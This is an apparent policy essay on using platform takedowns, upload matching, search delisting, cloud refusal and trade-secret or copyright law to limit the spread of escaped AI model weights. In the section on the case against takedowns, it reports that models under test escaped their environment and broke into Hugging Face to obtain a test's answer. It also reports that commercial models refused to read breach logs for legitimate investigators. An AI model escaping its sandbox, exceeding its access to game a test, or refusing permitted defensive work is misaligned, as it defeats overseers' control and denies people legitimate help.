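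A platform could measure the effect of a removal by recording weekly downloads of the model and its known copies for some months beforehand, and then continuing to count downloads of every copy it could identify. It would have to filter out bots, as the malicious repository shows, and it would still miss torrents and private copies. Hugging Face already has the logs for copies on its own servers, including any that it removed after the reports of July 2025.

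## Could hosting and search friction limit access to escaped model weights?

Platforms and search engines can do almost nothing to destroy every copy of escaped weights, but a partial recall may be within their reach.

### Why full recall fails

Suppose *n* people hold a copy and each deletes it with probability *d*, independently of the others. The chance that no copy remains is

*d*<sup>*n*</sup>.

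If 100 people hold copies and each deletes theirs with probability 0.95, the chance that every copy is deleted is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. On average five copies survive, and their owners can make more. For an even chance of eliminating every copy, each person would have to delete theirs with probability 0.993. With only ten holders, a probability of 0.95 already gives a 60% chance, so a developer that acts within hours of a small leak might get every copy deleted.

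The formula wrongly treats all holders alike. Ten employees of one contractor would probably all obey a court order, while a forum user who downloaded the file to preserve it will not. One such person makes the chance of full recall close to zero, whatever the other 99 holders do.

Still, if 95 of the 100 copies disappear, including those on well-known platforms, most people who don't yet have the model lose the easy way to get it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that nobody can reliably prevent people from using and sharing existing copies, but that ending service to a model can make it much less accessible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, describes removal by GitHub and Hugging Face as "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users", though motivated people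 can still find copies. Neither work measures how many people a removal stops.

### What platforms, search engines and cloud companies could do

The table lists five measures, with the legal grounds that exist today.

| Measure | Who must act | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| Remove repositories | Hosting platform | Its own terms, a copyright notice, or a trade secret claim |
| Match new uploads against the escaped file | Hosting platform | Its own terms; new law would probably be needed to compel it |
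| Put access behind a gate | Developer or hosting platform | Licence or platform terms |
| Delist search results | Search operator | A copyright notice, otherwise voluntary |
| Refuse to run the model | Cloud company | Its contract with the customer, or a trade secret claim once it knows |

Many programs fetch models automatically from their Hugging Face addresses, so removing a repository immediately stops those programs from working for new users. It also makes guides that link to the repository useless. But anyone with a copy of the model can upload it again under another name, as people did after earlier withdrawals. Casper and colleagues note that platforms already struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

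Matching uploads is meant to catch those copies, but hashes miss altered versions. If a compressed version stores the weight 0.4137 as 0.41, and rounds every other weight similarly, the two files have unrelated hashes even though their numbers are close. A better test would compare the numbers themselves. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests for whether two models were trained independently, and methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone. A developer can also build a watermark into the weights before anything leaks, by adding a faint pattern to the numbers or training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. Making a watermark both hard to notice and hard to remove is difficult, and all of these techniques are still research problems.

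Even a good test would require the developer of a stolen model to give the platform its weights, or at least a detailed summary of them, to compare uploads with. The developer might not want another company to store them. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, so a test that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce about 2,000 false matches. An uploader can also defeat any such comparison by encrypting the file and posting the password somewhere else.

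An access gate makes people accept conditions or identify themselves before they download a model. It works best before the model has escaped. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, so that the developer can watch how a limited group uses a model while the developer can still change its plans. Once one approved person shares the file, as happened with LLaMA, the gate only inconveniences people who follow the rules. A gate could still be useful after a withdrawal, because a platform that closed the public page could keep a gated one open for safety researchers.

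Unlike European delisting, delisting model weights would require a search engine to drop the link from every query, because people look for a model by its own name. The search engine would also have to drop forum posts and guides that mention where the file is. A torrent needs only a magnet link, a line of text that identifies the download, and people can share it in chat groups that search engines don't index. Delisting would therefore mostly affect people who know that a model exists but don't belong to a community that uses it.

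Cloud companies could refuse to run the model, and how well this works depends on what they sell. Some offer access to particular models, so they know which model they are running and can stop within minutes. That cuts off customers who don't have the hardware or patience to run it themselves. Others rent out computers, and what customers run on them is usually private. These companies could scan for known files, but the scan would miss altered or encrypted copies, and many legitimate customers would object to it. They could also check the identity of anyone who rents a large cluster of processors. This wouldn't reveal which model the customer runs, but it may discourage people who want to stay anonymous.

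### Which law could make them act?

Developers have so far relied mainly on copyright, which is a doubtful basis. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that American law probably doesn't protect model weights. Copyright requires a human author, but people choose only the data and methods, and an automated training process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Those numbers are also functional, more like a procedure than a text. A developer could claim instead that the weights contain its protected training data, but most of that data belongs to other people, and AI companies tend to argue in court that their models seldom store copies of it.

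*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024), by contrast, leaves open whether choosing data, algorithms and parameters is enough to make someone the author of the weights.

 

*Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, observes that weights are neither expressive works, which copyright protects, nor discrete inventions, which patents protect.

A copyright notice can still work, because the platform doesn't have to decide who is right. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host that promptly removes the material keeps its protection from liability. If the uploader contests the notice, the host generally restores the material after 10 to 14 working days unless the complainant sues. A developer that sued over weights would risk a judgment that copyright doesn't cover them, which would weaken every later notice. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually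 gave up sending notices about LLaMA as copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices. Licence terms help even less, since somebody who got the file from a torrent may never have agreed to any.

Trade secret law fits leaked and stolen weights better. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, argues that the weights of leading models comfortably meet the American definition of a trade secret. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, EU law also prohibits people from using or disclosing a secret if they knew, or should have known, that it came from someone who was disclosing it unlawfully. A letter from the developer could give a platform that knowledge. Trade secret law doesn't help a developer that published its weights openly and later regretted it.

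Trade secret protection can also disappear as copies spread. In October 1999 a program called DeCSS, which defeated the encryption on DVDs, appeared online, and the DVD industry's licensing body sued people who had posted it, including Andrew Bunner. In 2003 California's Supreme Court ruled that an order against posting the trade secrets would not violate free speech (Mondaq, *California Supreme Court finds trade secret protection may outweigh free speech claims*). But the licensing body lost when the case returned to the California Court of Appeal (*DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner*, 2004), because mass distribution had probably ended the code's secrecy before the body asked for the order (*California appellate court rules DeCSS ban unlawful*). A developer that quickly gets the first few copies of its weights removed therefore slows their spread and has more time to seek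 a court order while they are still secret.

The EU's Digital Services Act sets out how platforms must handle illegal content, but mostly leaves it to other laws to define what is illegal. Platforms must let people report such content, and can become liable if they know about it and don't act quickly. Someone who reports stolen weights still has to explain why they are unlawful, which means relying on trade secret or copyright law. If a platform removes something, it must give the uploader reasons. Governments may not require platforms to monitor everything they store, so requiring them to match all uploads against known files would be difficult under the Act. The largest search engines and platforms must also reduce systemic risks, including risks to public security. A regulator might apply that duty to a dangerous model, but this would be a new use of it.

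A new law could avoid these problems by specifying what is dangerous, for example by prohibiting the distribution of stolen weights above a certain capability. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones than leave that to companies' private terms. The new law would need a quick way to challenge mistakes, and it would apply only in the jurisdiction that passed it.

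### How weights differ from a delisted page

| | Delisted page | Escaped weights |
|---|---|---|
| Main routes | Searches for a name on a few search engines | Platforms, torrents, private copies and hosted services |
| After one visit | The reader knows the fact, but others still have to find the page | The user has a permanent copy and can pass it on |
| Substitutes | Other pages with the same story | Other open models, often nearly as capable |
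| Size | Usually trivial | From under a gigabyte to more than a terabyte |
| Skill needed | None | From one command to running a large server |
| Source of harm | Mostly many casual searchers | Many casual users or a few determined ones, depending on the model |

Because a downloaded copy is permanent, timing matters much more for removing model weights than for delisting. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model when platforms remove it, another 2,000 would otherwise download it each month, and removal prevents 80% of those new downloads. A year later, 14,800 people have it instead of 34,000, a reduction of 56%. If interest had already faded to 100 new downloads a month when the platforms acted, the same measures would have reduced the total by only 9%. By contrast, delisting a newspaper page after ten years can still help the person it names, because future employers have not yet searched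 for them.

File size adds friction, at least for the largest models. The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* reports that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes and take about 31 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. Few volunteers can afford to store and share many files that large, and few people own a computer that can run them. Most would need a cloud company, so these companies have more influence over large models than over small ones.

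If a lawful model is nearly as good as the escaped one, casual users have little reason to look for the escaped one, just as most people in the film experiment bought a film when a legal copy came first. But removing the escaped model then prevents little harm, because anyone who wants to misuse a model can use the lawful one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones. The gap is shorter in some fields. In September 2026 an American developer judged that a new open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If an escaped model's advantage lasts only months, platforms need to slow its spread only for those months, because slowing it later would prevent little harm.

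The last row of the table matters most. Much of the harm from models that make fake nude images of classmates or imitate celebrities comes from large numbers of people with little skill. A model that helps plan a major cyberattack is closer to the earlier example in which a tenth of the users do nine tenths of the harm. Hardware and expertise also limit that group, but hosting platforms don't control either of them.

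### How much does Hugging Face control?

The best data come from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an anonymous paper under review that covers 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. The platform counts at most one download per person, per model, per day. In the study, 2,875 of the 851,000 models, about 0.3%, accounted for 49.6% of downloads. Staff could plausibly monitor a few thousand popular models, but not two million.

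Repackaging is concentrated as well. Three groups that mostly convert other developers' models into convenient formats accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. If they refused to convert an escaped model, many people who depend on a ready-made version would have to wait for somebody less well known to make one. Most downloads are of small models. In 2025 the mean downloaded model had about 20 billion parameters, but the median had 406 million, which is under a gigabyte at two bytes per parameter. Most Hugging Face users therefore download models that nearly any computer can run. Gated models made up less than 4% of downloads, so few users are used to identifying themselves to get a model.

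These figures describe concentration within Hugging Face. Nobody seems to have measured its share of all downloads, which affects how much a removal would limit access. If the platform supplied 70% of a model's new users and a quarter of those found another source after a removal, the number of new users would fall by 0.7 × 0.75, or about 53%. If it supplied 30%, the fall would be about 23%. Its share might be much lower for an escaped model than for an ordinary one, because a leak can begin on a forum or torrent site and never depend on Hugging Face.

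The number of altered versions is another difficulty. By March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). Qwen is an extreme case because its developer encourages people to adapt it. An escaped model that platforms removed in its first week would have far fewer, partly because people who adapt models want others to find and use their work.

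### The case for friction

Supporters can defend these measures without claiming that they would stop a foreign intelligence agency, because most people who might misuse a model are less determined. They use whatever appears at the top of a list, comes in a format that works on their computer, or runs on a website. Removing the escaped model from all three places at once could stop a large share of them, and the studies of pirate websites suggest that closing several routes together works better than closing one.

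Friction also affects how an escaped model develops after it leaks. Volunteers improve a widely available model by compressing it, removing its safeguards, writing instructions and fixing problems. Much of this work depends on a public place where people can find and compare one another's versions. Without one, an escaped model may remain as awkward to use as when it leaked.

Some serious attackers also seem to rely on convenient tools. In September and October 2026, somebody breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using an openly available Chinese security-testing program that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker might have succeeded without these tools, but probably more slowly.

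Delay is the best argument for limiting access to a model with dangerous cyber abilities. If few people can use it for three months, software companies have three months to find and fix the flaws it could exploit. This helps only if the companies use the time. Delay is useful even if everyone who wants the model eventually gets it.

### The case against

A capable group needs only one copy of the weights, and will probably get it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen weights could put the most capable models in the hands of people who face none of the legal or commercial pressures on a developer. It reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. But a state that stole them would have no reason to post them on Hugging Face, and removing public copies would not affect it. The models' safeguards would not delay such a group for long either.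 Casper and colleagues note that removing the protection may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even for models built to resist tampering. On this view, friction mainly stops the people who would have done the least harm, while letting officials believe they have dealt with the problem.

Removal can also draw attention to a leak, because platforms that publish the notices they receive may show readers exactly which files to look for. This is probably a minor concern for a leading company's stolen model, since the theft would be widely reported anyway. It matters more for an obscure model with a dangerous ability that few people have noticed, so removing such a model quietly would be better than publishing a notice.

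The most serious objection is that takedown powers would harm people who use open models for good purposes. Hugging Face, for example, used an open model to investigate a breach of its systems in July 2026. OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to obtain the solution to a test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Hugging Face had to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. The Next Web reports that commercial American models refused to process the logs, which contained working attack code, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs away from outside companies.

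Zhipu had released GLM 5.2 openly, so a rule limited to stolen or leaked weights would not have prevented the investigation. The case is an argument against broad powers over open models, and against assuming that defenders can always use a commercial service. It leaves open whether platforms should keep hosting weights that a thief uploaded. American companies could also have avoided the problem by giving vetted investigators a version of their models that would read attack code.

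Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, objects to any regulation of weights. He compares weights to steel, commercial access to engines, and finished applications to cars, and points out that governments crash-test cars rather than steel. He argues that restricting weights would hurt a laboratory adapting a model for rare diseases as much as anyone planning harm. The Next Web observes that his company profits from distributing weights, but he is right that a regulator can see how somebody uses an application far more easily than how they use a file. The comparison is weaker for a model that is dangerous on its own, because the person who downloads it can use it directly to cause harm.

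A narrow power would meet much of this objection. It could cover only weights that left the developer against its wishes, require evidence of that, and expire once openly available models were equally capable. Mistakes would still happen, so uploaders would need a quick way to appeal. After the Claude Code leak, for example, thousands of repositories were wrongly removed.

### What governments are considering

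Current American proposals mostly concern who uses a model, not where people can download it. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published an investigation of Chinese open models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They warn that someone can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products that don't disclose its origin. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, building American alternatives, and requiring an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.

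Developers released these Chinese models on purpose, so they are not escaped weights, but they could become escaped weights if China decided to restrict them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), an American think tank, described a debate in Beijing in July about export controls on Chinese AI models. New controls could keep future models in China, but copies of the existing ones are already on American computers. Delangue puts Chinese models at 41% of Hugging Face's downloads over the past year.

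Developers have little control over such copies, as the companies in the House investigation show. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. The developers therefore had no contract to cancel or account to close. Airbnb runs its customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months. Both companies would presumably obey a law against using a model, which makes them much easier to stop than a criminal. But a company can remove only the models it knows it has, and to identify those in software it bought from others, it would need the kind of list that the chairs propose.
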